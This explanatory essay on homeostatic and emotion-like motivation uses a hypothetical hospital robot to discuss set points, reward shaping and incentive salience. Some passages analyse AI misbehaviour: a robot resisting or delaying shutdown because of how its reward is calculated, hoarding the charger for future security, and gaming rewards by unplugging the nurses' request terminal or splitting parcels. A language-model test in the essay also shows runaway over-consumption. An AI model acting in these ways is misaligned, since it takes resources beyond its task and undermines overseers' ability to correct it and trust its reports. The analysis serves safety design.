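Euclidean distance is easy to work with, but when the motor is cool and only the battery is low, it makes each unit of charge earn exactly 1, however empty the battery is. Rats, by contrast, work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this by making n larger than m and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, four units of charge earn 64 when the battery starts at 0 and 32 when it starts at 4. The same setting makes the robot cautious. Starting from a full charge of 10, a route that certainly uses two units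 produces a drive of 4. A route that is equally likely to use nothing or four units produces an average drive of 8, although it uses the same amount of charge on average.

A large deficit in one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the motor heats up until its cooling margin is 2, the four units of charge that brought a reward of 3.50 under Euclidean distance bring only 1.75. The robot therefore gives most weight to whichever need is in the worst state, without a separate rule for ranking them. Keramati and Gutkin describe the same pattern in animals: hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

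There is an apparent problem with paying for changes in D, since rewards of this kind can cancel out over a whole trip, as Ng and his colleagues showed. That would happen here if the robot counted future rewards in full, but the discount factor γ prevents it. The reward for one step splits into two parts:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

The part in brackets is potential-based, and over a long run it adds up to the starting value of D whatever the robot does. The rest is a small penalty for each step the robot spends away from its set points. Maximizing discounted reward is therefore the same as minimizing the discounted sum of deviations, which Keramati and Gutkin proved for continuous time.

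Suppose the motor is cool and the charge is 4, so D is 6. One robot charges to 10 at once and gets a reward of 6. Another first lets its charge drop to 1, for a reward of −3, and then charges to 10, for a reward of 9. Without discounting, both robots get a total of 6, but when γ is 0.9, the second gets −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1.

The penalty can easily be too small. Designers who want a far-sighted robot set γ close to 1, and at 0.99 the penalty is a hundredth of D per step. A robot that spent 100 steps six units short of charge would lose at most 6 points, less than the 10 it gets for a single delivery. If the robot has other rewards as well, subtracting D itself at every step may be safer.

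An agent with set points can learn to act before something goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature became smaller. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that the cue had come to trigger warming in advance. Simulated agents that received the homeostatic reward learned the same response. The robot could likewise learn to top up its battery before the long night round.

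Keramati and Gutkin also found that their agents learned to avoid dangerous extremes without visiting them. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units away. An agent that moves at random usually turns back before it has gone far, and by then it has learned that moving outward brings punishment. This result is reassuring for a battery that drains slowly, but less so for a motor that can go from 66 °C to 95 °C on one steep ramp, because the robot can't learn from a series of small steps.

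### Whether having enough makes an agent safe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the standard example of how a drive with no limit can go wrong. It is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it ends up converting the whole world into them. If the AI had a set point of 5,000 clips, making more than that would add nothing to its score, or even lower it.

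Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, add that too much of a homeostatic variable harms the very objective the agent is pursuing. An agent that cared only about its body temperature would still have a reason to turn the heating down when it got too hot. For goods like money, where more is usually still useful but each addition is worth less than the last, they recommend diminishing returns instead of a set point.

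Henry and colleagues (2025), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, apply a similar idea to actions. They imagine an office worker who can use five paperclips and finds extra ones a nuisance. Time matters too, since a fourth slice of pizza is more welcome two hours after the third. Their proposed agent would keep a database of behaviours, ask people about any unlike those it already knew, and calculate how often it could repeat each one before the harm outweighed the benefit. This would solve the paperclip problem, as they claim, if the harm came from the number of paperclips, but the agent might also do harm through something nobody thought to put in the database.

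A more serious difficulty is that an agent can have enough now and still be unsure of having enough tomorrow. Suppose the hospital's robots share one charger, and our robot has a 10 per cent chance of finding it occupied when it needs it. If an occupied charger would leave the robot with a drive of 6, its expected drive is 0.6. It can reduce this to zero by parking in front of the charger all night, even though its battery is already at the set point. In Morgan Waser's similar account of human motivation, people have bounded physical needs and want to be sure of meeting them in future, so they develop a drive to collect resources. The same paper quotes Omohundro's warning that AIs without goals to the contrary may "behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources".

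Set points still help here, because the gains from extra security shrink. If the chance of finding the charger occupied is already down to 1 per cent, cutting it to 0.1 per cent improves the robot's expected drive by only 0.054, and the next tenfold cut improves it by 0.0054. A small penalty for getting in other robots' way would soon outweigh these gains. By contrast, an AI that values every paperclip equally gains as much from the next billion clips as from the last billion, so a fixed penalty will not hold it back for long. The designer still has to supply the robot's penalty, because a robot concerned only with its battery and its motor has no reason to move away from the charger.

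An agent can also be wrong about whether it has enough. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the value of food from its taste, before digesting it, and that this is why they will work for saccharine, which is sweet but not nourishing. In an experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, even though water by either route quenched their thirst. Similarly, if the robot's gauge is stuck at 4, the robot will keep charging however full its battery is. Set points also don't remove the incentive to cheat. A robot whose set point is zero outstanding requests has a reason to unplug the terminal where nurses enter them, just as a robot that earns points for each delivery has a reason to split one parcel into two.

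An energy drive may also make a robot resist being switched off. Bach describes physiological drives as ones that "implicitly seek physical survival", and a robot that is off can't keep its battery charged. The strength of this motive depends on how the designer calculates the reward. If the reward is the fall in D, and the robot earns nothing more once it is off, then a robot with a drive of 6.32 still has up to 6.32 points to gain by recovering, so it has a reason to delay the shutdown until it has charged. At its set points it has nothing to gain, and since its battery will run down again, it would do slightly better if the engineer switched it off. If the designer instead gives the robot one point for every minute it spends at its set points, each extra minute adds as much reward as the last, so the robot has a reason to keep running indefinitely even though the amount of charge it seeks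 is limited.

### Language models with set points in their instructions

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models would keep to set points explained to them. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest homeostatic task, the model is given a variable's current level and target, and replies with a whole number for the amount to consume. The level rises by that amount and changes by a random whole number between −5 and 3. Each unit consumed earns 1 point. If the level is more than 10 away from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of deviation.

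The random changes average −1, so the model needs to consume about one unit per turn. If the level gets too high, the model can only wait for it to drift down. There is little to gain from consuming more than needed, because each extra unit adds only one point, while being 11 units above the target subtracts 110 points every turn until the level falls.

A harder version has two such variables, which don't affect each other. In another task, the model harvests a resource that grows back faster when more of it is left. In the last task, the model allocates up to ten units a turn between two growing totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for letting one get ahead. The instructions explained the rules, and the model could see all its past actions and rewards, with a separate score for each objective. Each model played every task ten times, for 100 turns each time.

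Some runs went well from start to finish. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of turns, then began to consume more and more, far beyond the target, neglect one objective for the other, or repeat a pattern that the task didn't call for. These failures began long before the context window was full. Both models could wait for an excess to subside when there was one variable, but had trouble when there were two, even though the two were independent.

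Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures resemble runaway optimisation, but they also suggest that the models may simply have been copying their earlier answers. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so one that has just answered 2, 3 and 5 may answer 8 next, whatever has happened to its score. Hiding the earlier answers would help tell the two explanations apart. The current level and the rules are enough to play well, so a model that was only copying itself should improve once its earlier answers are hidden.

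The evidence has other limits. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task only ten times and identified the patterns by reading the logs, and much more capable models have appeared since. The tests also don't show that homeostatic rewards fail, because the rewards were numbers in a prompt and did not train the models. A model could read and understand them and still not act on them. Keramati and Gutkin's agents, by contrast, changed their behaviour in response to each reward. Describing a point of satisfaction to a language model is probably not a reliable way to give it one.

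### Learning which need comes first

Homeostatic reward gives priority to the need furthest from its set point, but that isn't always sensible. If the only charger in the building is broken, the robot should stop looking for power and use its remaining charge to get the blood samples to a nurse. In Bach's design, a need's priority also depends on whether the agent has an opportunity to meet it and how likely the agent is to succeed. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, tried to get an agent to learn such priorities for itself.

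Liu and colleagues train the two layers of their agent one after the other. The inner layer learns to act under any weighting of its objectives, such as 80 per cent energy and 20 per cent achievement. The researchers then freeze this layer and train an outer network that sets the weights based on the current situation. The outer network receives 1 point for each step the agent survives and none for energy or achievement.

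Changing the weights can change what the hospital robot does. Suppose its inner layer predicts 5 points of energy and no achievement from going to the charger, and −2 points of energy and 10 of achievement from making a delivery. With weights of 0.8 on energy and 0.2 on achievement, the charger scores 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the delivery scores 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, so the robot charges. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the scores are 1.5 and 6.4, so it makes the delivery. Liu and colleagues call the learned weighting an "emotional preference", but they use the term only for this shifting of priorities and don't claim that the agent feels anything.

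The main test used a grid of nine squares, with a tree holding one to four fruits and a box holding one to three batteries. The agent started with 6 units of energy, and every action used one. A fruit was worth 5 points of achievement, and a battery restored the energy to full. The agent could also ask for help, which ended the episode. Liu and colleagues compared the learned weights with fixed weights, two hand-written rules, and an agent they trained directly to survive, averaging results over 200,000 episodes.

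| How the agent sets its priorities | Steps survived | Episodes in which it asked for help | Fruits collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 64% | 1.37 |
| Rule: energy first while any battery is left | 14.53 | 100% | 1.24 |
| Rule: mostly energy when energy is 3 or less | 11.81 | 90% | 1.47 |
| Best fixed weights (half and half) | 12.88 | 100% | 1.75 |
| Energy only | 11.98 | 100% | 0.43 |
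| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 3% | 0.09 |

The learned weights changed with the situation. In 93.3 per cent of the cases where the network put all the weight on achievement, no batteries were left to collect. It had learned to stop seeking energy when none was available. A rule of seeking energy when it runs low did worse than the best fixed weighting, so a drive that responds only to the size of the energy shortfall can be a poor guide to action. But a one-line rule based on the remaining batteries came within half a step of the learned weights. Changing priorities with the situation helped, but learning them from scratch added little in a world this small.

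The agent without any weights survived longest. Liu and colleagues explain that the outer network can only choose among behaviours the inner layer has learned, and they prove that the gap would disappear if those behaviours included the best possible ones. In a larger test, which added danger zones and a third objective of safety, the agent with learned weights survived 14.81 steps and the directly trained agent survived 16.26. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both worlds are artificial grids and that survival was the only overall goal they tried. Their network also has no memory, so it can't have anything like a mood that outlasts its cause.

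The requests for help are relevant to the worry about self-preservation. The agent that cared only about energy asked for help in practically every episode. It lost a point of energy reward with each step, so once the batteries were gone it did better by ending the episode. The agent that earned a point for every step it survived almost never asked. In this small world, the motive to keep going came from rewarding survival, and an energy drive without that reward led the agent to end the episode instead.

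The agent with learned weights also earned its points by surviving, yet it asked for help in 64 per cent of episodes. Liu and colleagues prove that if the inner layer would choose the same action under every weighting, the outer network cannot prevent that action. Asking for help was apparently such an action in some situations. A designer might use this to protect a behaviour, such as letting an engineer switch the robot off. She would train the inner layer to choose that behaviour under every weighting, then freeze the layer. The protection would be incomplete, since the agent didn't ask for help in the other 36 per cent of episodes, and a robot that can't override a behaviour may still learn to avoid the situations that trigger it.

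## Teaching the agent what to want and what to avoid

The hospital robot now receives reward for moving toward its set points for charge and cooling, and its designer adds a 4-point penalty for each near-collision with a person. These rules don't cover blind corners, lift lobbies or the blue light above the charger, which matter only because of what tends to follow them. The designer could never list all such things, so the robot has to learn a value for each one it meets.

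### Learning from what comes next

The simplest learning rule moves an estimate part of the way toward whatever has just happened:

V ← V + a(r − V)

Here V is the value the robot currently attaches to a cue, r is the reward that follows the cue, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how far the estimate moves each time. The difference r − V is the prediction error. Suppose a blind corner near the laboratory has meant nothing to the robot so far, and then it nearly runs into someone there on three passes in a row. With r = −4 and a = 0.5, the value changes like this:

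| Pass | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −3.5 |

Each pass closes half of the remaining gap. After the third pass, the robot registers most of the badness of a near-collision when it sees the corner, before anyone appears.

If the hospital then puts up a mirror and the near-collisions stop, r is 0 on every pass and the value fades to −1.75, −0.88 and −0.44. A designer can choose a smaller a so that one freak event counts for less, but the value then changes more slowly. With a = 0.1, the value reaches only −1.1 after three near-collisions, and an aversion takes 22 safe passes to lose nine tenths of its strength.

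The aversion also fades only if the robot goes past the corner. If the aversion makes it take another corridor, it never learns about the mirror, and the value stays at −3.5. The designer could occasionally send it past at low speed to check. She could also let old values decay with time, though the robot would then forget real dangers too.

So far only the corner has a value. To extend learning to whatever leads up to the corner, the designer can use a version of the rule called temporal-difference learning, which counts the value of the next situation s′ as part of what has just happened:

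V(s) ← V(s) + a[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the robot always reaches the corner from a lift lobby. If the corner's value is −3.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, one more pass lowers the lobby's value from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3.5), or about −1.6, although nothing bad has ever happened there. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, compares this to how fear spreads in people. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest the zoo. The spread has limits in the robot because discounting weakens the aversion a little with each step back, and good outcomes offset bad ones in a lobby that usually leads somewhere pleasant.

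The rule also doesn't specify which cues the robot should link to a bad outcome. At the moment of a near-collision it may have seen the corner, a yellow bin and a wet floor, and it will link the near-collision to whichever of these the designer has given it as cues. Animals have useful biases about which cues to link to which outcomes. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a noise sounded. Rats that then received shocks later avoided the light and noise, while rats that became sick avoided the flavour. A designer can build in similar biases, for example by letting the robot link motor heat only to slopes and loads, so that it never learns to avoid the yellow bin because its motor overheated nearby.

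### Incentive salience

Values learned in this way are based on past experience and adjust too slowly to keep up with the robot's needs, which change by the hour. The robot usually reaches the charger with a low battery, so it learns a high value for the blue light. After a full charge, that value is still just as high, and the rule will lower it only after several pointless visits.

Animals seem to adjust faster. Psychologists use the term incentive salience for the pull of a cue, the quality that makes an animal notice it and go toward it. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed that the brain works out this pull afresh at each encounter by combining what the animal has learned with the present state of its body. In one version of their model,

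pull = κr + γV(s′)

where r is the learned reward that belongs to the cue at hand, γV(s′) is the discounted value of what comes after it, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is a positive number that depends on the current need. When κ is 1, the pull equals the ordinary learned value. Suppose the blue light has r = 4 and nothing of interest follows. A low battery might set κ to 2, giving a pull of 8, and a full battery might set it to 0.1, giving a pull of 0.4. The change takes effect the next time the robot sees the light, and the stored 4 stays as it was. Each need has its own κ, so an overheated motor does not make the charger more attractive.

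Multiplying by a positive number can't turn an aversion into an attraction. Suppose the robot has learned to avoid the pharmacy's cold store, with a value of −2, because its battery delivers less charge in the cold. When its motor overheats, the cold store is a good place to be, but multiplying by a κ of 20 would give it a pull of −40. Zhang and colleagues instead add the logarithm of κ, which makes the pull −2 + log 20, or about 1. A negative κ would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference. Three salt solutions worth −1, −2 and −3 would become worth 1, 2 and 3, making the most disgusting one the best. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the mildest on top. Because one has to know whether the sign should change before choosing to multiply or add, the model describes reversals better than it predicts them.

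*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) provides striking evidence for a sudden reversal. The researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

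Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the salt lever without any salt, and the rats went over to it, sniffed it and gnawed it the first time it appeared. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats had lost much of their interest in the salt lever, even though they had liked the solution the last time they tasted it.

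The learning rule alone can't produce this result. It would give the lever a strongly negative value when it first reappeared, and showing the lever without salt would only let that value fade toward zero. Robinson and Berridge concede that practice with the sugar lever may have made the rats more easily attracted to any lever, but that doesn't explain why they ignored the third one. Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, raises a more serious doubt. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and their feed was probably slightly salty, so they could have learned earlier that salt is good when they lack it. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than an inborn response but worth testing.

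A designer can get the same flexibility without a separate κ if the robot remembers what a cue leads to instead of how good it was. Suppose the robot has learned that the blue light precedes two units of charge, and its motor is cool. With the set points from Keramati and Gutkin's model, two units are worth +2 when the charge is 4 and −2 when it is 10, because charging would then overshoot. The light's value therefore changes automatically with the battery's charge. Salt worked the same way in simulations for *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023). Once the simulated rats had enough sodium, drinking more produced a negative prediction error. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports a similar pattern in real rats. The taste of salt normally pushed the activity of their dopamine neurons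 below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it set off larger bursts than sugar had.

### "Wanting" without "liking"

In the salt experiment, the rats' enjoyment changed along with their attraction. When they tasted the solution, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do with sugar. But enjoyment and attraction can also change separately. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* argues that different brain circuits produce them. "Wanting", the paper's word for incentive salience, depends on large systems that use dopamine, while "liking", the pleasure itself, comes from smaller and more fragile systems that don't. The paper describes addiction as wanting that drugs have amplified, which would explain why some people crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

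Zhang and colleagues tested this by teaching rats that a first cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. They then gave some rats amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, and recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that many reward signals pass through. The drug raised the response to the second cue almost at once, with no new learning, and left the response to the sugar unchanged. Their formula predicts this pattern. If the sugar is worth 4, κ is 3 and γ is 0.9, the second cue has a pull of 3 × 4 = 12. No reward arrives with the first cue itself, so κ has no effect there and the pull is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. This interpretation assumes that motivation peaks at the second cue. The rats' behaviour supported that assumption, because they poked their noses into the sugar dish far more often during the second cue.

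A faulty κ in a robot can survive any amount of experience. Suppose a software update leaves the κ for charging stuck at 5. The robot visits the charger repeatedly, and the learning rule correctly settles on an average value of 1 for the blue light. The pull is still 5 × 1 = 5, enough to draw the robot away from a delivery it values at 3, if its action rule compares the two directly. This can happen even when its planner accurately predicts that the stop will waste four minutes. The learned value is already right, so no prediction error remains to correct. Zhang and colleagues describe a "firewall" that protects learned values from passing appetites. In this robot, the same separation prevents accurate knowledge from restraining a faulty appetite.

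The designer can reduce the risk by recalculating κ from the battery sensor at every step, capping it, and logging both the pull and the learned value so an engineer notices when they diverge. If the robot computes values from remembered outcomes and set points, it has no κ to get stuck, though a faulty battery gauge would have a similar effect.

The gap between wanting and liking also affects machines that try to learn what people value by watching them. Sotala describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and gets the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that assumed their choices showed their preferences would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

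### Fixed code and learned concepts

A robot that remembers outcomes needs a part that treats charge as good and contact as bad from the start. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the brain has such a part. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The learning subsystem starts with no knowledge and builds concepts from experience. The genome fixes the steering subsystem, which, among other functions, issues the rewards that shape the desires the learning subsystem develops.

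The difficulty is that the fixed part exists before the concepts do. Evolution could not write "avoid debt" into the genome, because nobody can predict which of a person's neurons will come to represent debt. The robot's designer faces the same problem. The robot's vision network will probably develop a pattern for drip stands, but when she writes the reward code she doesn't know which of the network's thousands of numbers will make up that pattern, and retraining may change which ones do.

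In Byrnes's account, the brain gets round this with predictors that connect the two subsystems. A robot could do it in four steps:

1. The fixed code reads a simple sensor it can rely on, such as the switch in the bumper.
2. A predictor takes in the vision network's internal activity and estimates the chance that the switch will close within two seconds.
3. Each contact, or absence of contact, corrects the predictor.
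4. The fixed code subtracts points whenever the estimate is high.

After some practice, the robot becomes cautious around drip stands and beds with lowered side rails, although its fixed code refers only to the bumper.

The salt experiment fits this picture. A predictor had learned that the lever meant salt was coming, and it made the same prediction before and after the injections. The response to that prediction changed because an inborn circuit treats salt as good when the body lacks it. Byrnes distinguishes predictors for specific things, like salt or pain, from a general one that estimates how well things are going overall. The general predictor learns only from how good things have been before, so its estimate can be wrong when the body enters a new state.

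Byrnes uses the distinction to explain an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to contradict the salt result. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty and no longer hungry, they favoured the lever only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. Byrnes suggests that the results differed because of the delay before the reward. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, but a rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. In his view, specific predictions fade over even a few seconds of delay or distraction, while the general one extends much further ahead.

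One of Balleine's studies provides some support for this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but then mostly didn't open the flap to get the food. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off cheerfully to buy more watermelon, and felt nausea only when he came close to the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily reactions in people do respond to distant prospects. He also accepts that salt and sugar water may simply involve different predictors. The broad explanation seems plausible, but the experiments don't rule out others.

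The designer can choose how far ahead each of her robot's predictors looks. A contact predictor that looks two seconds ahead will slow the robot at a corner but won't affect its choice of route. One that looks five minutes ahead could affect both speed and route, but it would be wrong more often, and the fixed code would punish the robot for many collisions that were never going to happen.

This method needs a sensor that supplies the right answer at least some of the time. The bumper does that for contact, but no sensor on the robot detects a spoiled blood sample or a breach of a patient's privacy. The designer could label examples by hand and train a predictor on them, but it would learn whatever separates her examples, which may not be what she meant. The planner makes this worse because it searches for plans that score well, and some will score well only because the predictor is wrong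 about them, such as approaching people from the side where the camera sees worst. The problem is worst for rewards based on sympathy or approval, which depend on what other people feel and think.

### Human values as concepts charged with affect

Sotala's proposal applies the same learning theory to people, to define human values in a way that a machine could learn. He suggests that values are concepts that group together situations in which we have been rewarded, and that we come to value these concepts for their own sake. On his account, the brain stores at least part of its value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries. Someone who values honesty, for example, would find the idea of honesty pleasant because it has been associated with rewards on many different occasions.

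A learner benefits from concepts like these because it can't learn about every situation separately. Sotala points to a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games. Researchers who examined how it represented *Space Invaders* found that it placed screens of similar value close together, even when they looked different. The hospital robot could benefit similarly. If it attaches its −3.5 to the concept of a blind corner rather than to one corner near the laboratory, it will be careful at every blind corner in a new wing on its first day there. But this depends on it forming a suitable concept. If it has instead formed the concept "places near the laboratory", it will avoid the laboratory.

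In Sotala's account, feelings can also depend on context, as they would have to if they encoded value. A familiar street can feel threatening to someone walking home alone at night, and salt appeals to a salt-starved rat. As evidence that such feelings influence decisions, he cites surveys in which people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after accounting for their general worldview. But supporting nuclear power may itself make people feel good about it, so surveys like this can't show that the feeling came first.

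An agent that learns the reasons for people's preferences, rather than just a list of them, can still use those reasons when the world changes. American law once held that landowners owned all the space above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court decided that ownership stopped at some height. According to Sotala, they did so because the new rule took away little that landowners cared about and made air travel possible. A machine that had recorded only "people prefer to own the sky above their land" could not have worked that out.

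Wanting and liking can diverge, and Sotala chooses liking as the one that reveals a person's values, because wanting without liking looks more like compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It works well for addiction, but a nurse may value staying with a dying patient without craving or enjoying it, and a machine that inferred values from pleasant feelings could miss one of the things she cares about most.

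### Whether an aversive signal could be suffering

One moral objection to building a robot that learns to dread corners is that it may suffer. If fear and pain in animals involve suffering, a designer who copies their function may create suffering too, possibly in a thousand robots. Defining emotion by its function doesn't remove this worry, because many philosophers hold that a state's causal role is what makes it pain. On their view, the worry becomes more serious as the robot's state more closely copies that role.

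A negative reward is poor evidence of suffering by itself. As Zhang and colleagues note, an agent's best policy stays the same if the designer adds one constant to every reward. The designer could add 10 at every step, so that an uneventful step earned 10 and a near-collision earned 6. No reward would then be negative, but the robot should learn to behave as before, as long as it can't change how many steps it takes. This argument covers only agents that use reward just to rank their options. Emotion-like motivation calls for a robot that also drops its plans and fixes its sensors on the threat whenever a value falls below zero, so the zero point affects its behavior.

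Borotschnig tries to address the worry through design. In the March 2026 revision of his paper, he asks whether a machine can have emotion-like control without the features that major theories associate with consciousness, and he describes a controller meant to show that it can. The controller combines current needs with remembered episodes, as his definition of emotion requires.

Suppose the robot is at the foot of the ramp outside radiology with its charge at 4, and the only free charger is at the top. Its need for charge favours the policy "approach". The controller categorises the scene, for example as "steep and crowded", and searches its memory for episodes in the same category. Each episode records the emotional values at the time, the policy the robot tried and how well it worked. If three episodes match, with values of −5, −4 and −3, the controller receives the average, −4, and a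 hint to withdraw. It gets no details of the earlier climbs, and Borotschnig compares the result to a hunch.

The controller then combines the two sources. Suppose the designer adds them. If the need contributes +3 towards approaching, the total is −1 and the robot withdraws. If its charge were down to 1, the need might contribute +6 and the robot would climb. Afterwards, the robot evaluates the result and stores a new episode, so one bad climb can affect the next decision without any retraining.

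Borotschnig leaves out four features:

| Excluded feature | What this would rule out in the robot |
|---|---|
| Global broadcast, in which many subsystems can read and reuse the same open-ended information | A common scratchpad for vision, planning and speech |
| Representations of the system's own internal states | A reading of "fear = 0.8" that the robot's own controller uses |
| An autobiography built from separate episodes | A running summary of what has happened to it over the years |
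| Learning that adjusts several modules together | Training the whole robot as one network |

The first exclusion comes from global workspace theory, which holds that a mental content is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The second comes from higher-order theories, which hold that a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it. Borotschnig allows more ordinary versions of all four. For example, the robot may send its fear reading to an engineer's screen, as long as it never feeds back into the robot's decisions, and it may put a date on each episode.

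How reassuring this is depends on what one thinks consciousness is. Borotschnig's exclusions concern what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report. Suffering involves phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be the robot. Borotschnig connects the two by assuming that adding features of access consciousness makes feeling at least slightly more likely. He says that his constraints don't make consciousness impossible and that breaking them doesn't by itself make a system conscious.

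Some scientists would reject the assumption. The neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms have argued that feeling begins in the brainstem, with the regulation of bodily needs, and that reflection and autobiography came later. If they are right, Borotschnig has removed only the less important features. His design still has a need, a gap between its present and desired levels, and a positive or negative signal that drives action, which are the features that matter most on their view. The design would then hardly change the risk, although it does lower it according to some leading theories.

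Leaving the features out also limits how the robot can reason. A route planner that handles only corridors and travel times, and exchanges a few fixed signals with the drives, might satisfy all four constraints. A robot that reasons with a language model probably would not, because the model's working text can hold any content, and the robot would use the same text for planning, speaking and interpreting what it sees. Borotschnig doesn't let a designer avoid this problem by calling the whole robot a single module, so a designer who wants drives alongside open-ended reasoning can't rely on his argument to show that nothing in the robot suffers.

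## Letting urgent concerns interrupt the agent's thinking

A robot that has learned to avoid blind corners can still run into someone at one if it is occupied with planning the afternoon's deliveries. The learned warning helps only if it reaches the planner in time. The designer therefore has to decide which concerns can interrupt planning and how easily, and how to keep the same concern from interrupting again ten seconds later.

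### Simon's argument for interrupts

Simon began with the limits of human attention, which he put at about seven familiar items in a tenth of a second. He also thought a mind doing many things in parallel would have trouble acting coherently. If two parts of it keep using each other's results, each must track how recent those results are, and whatever coordinates them has to work serially.

A serial processor can still do a lot with a hierarchy of routines. "Deliver to Ward 6" calls "take the lift", which calls "press the button", and each returns control when it succeeds, does well enough, runs out of time or runs out of methods. The processor can also alternate between goals on a fixed timetable instead of queueing them. A single goal can combine several motives, as when a gentleman satisfies his hunger only with cooked, legally bought roast beef, eaten with a knife and fork.

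The queue works only if the needs together take up a small part of the agent's time and each is detectable well before it becomes critical. The robot's battery meets the second condition, since at 25 per cent it has about two hours left and a delivery takes ten minutes. The motor doesn't, because it can overheat in a single climb of the ramp.

For needs like the motor's, Simon added a noticing process and an interrupt. The noticing process runs alongside the main program, either in parallel or by taking frequent turns on the same processor. When it detects an urgent need, it suspends the main program, which the agent may later resume or abandon. Simon listed three sources of interrupts: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily supplies that are running out, and associations in memory, as when a thought makes someone anxious. For bodily supplies, he proposed that each drive grows with the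 time since the agent last satisfied it and interrupts on reaching a threshold. A drive grows faster when the body can store less of what it needs.

The interrupt also has to start a suitable response. Simon's example is a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft and begins a long, organised sequence of actions. He thought emotion usually interrupts behaviour in this useful way and only sometimes disrupts it. He admitted that his theory probably didn't explain the intense emotion a person may feel while listening to music, since that emotion doesn't interrupt anything.

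Simon's argument applies to any machine whose planner is slower than some of the hazards it faces. A second processor running the monitors would let the robot detect hazards while it plans, but the robot has only one set of wheels, so something would still have to decide which concern controls them.

### Insistence and the filter

An agent that stopped for every concern would never finish anything. But the agent would have to think about a concern to judge properly whether it deserves attention, and that thinking would itself be an interruption. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) builds on Sloman's earlier answer to this problem. Each new motive gets a quick, rough score called its insistence, and a filter lets the motive through only if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher when the agent is already doing something important and urgent.

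Insistence is meant to reflect importance and urgency, but it can be wrong about both. A goal's importance depends on what the agent ultimately cares about and whether it has another way to get it. Its urgency depends on when it will be too late to act, or how much worse things get the longer the agent waits. Working these out takes thought, so the filter must rely on crude signs. A rattling tray might be more insistent than an overdue brake inspection because the tray makes noise, even though the inspection is important. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) gives the extreme example of a tune stuck in someone's head, which can keep drawing attention with no importance or urgency.

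Beaudoin and Sloman proposed to study the filter in a simulated nursery. A robot "nursemaid" looks after robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of charge, or start hitting one another when crowded. Simpler robots, the nannies, report more problems to the nursemaid than it can deal with. Beaudoin was still implementing this design at the time of the 1991 paper, so the paper explains why such an agent needs a filter but doesn't show how well one works.

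For the hospital robot, the designer can set the threshold by comparing costs. An alarm should pass when

chance that the alarm is real × cost of missing the hazard > cost of the interruption

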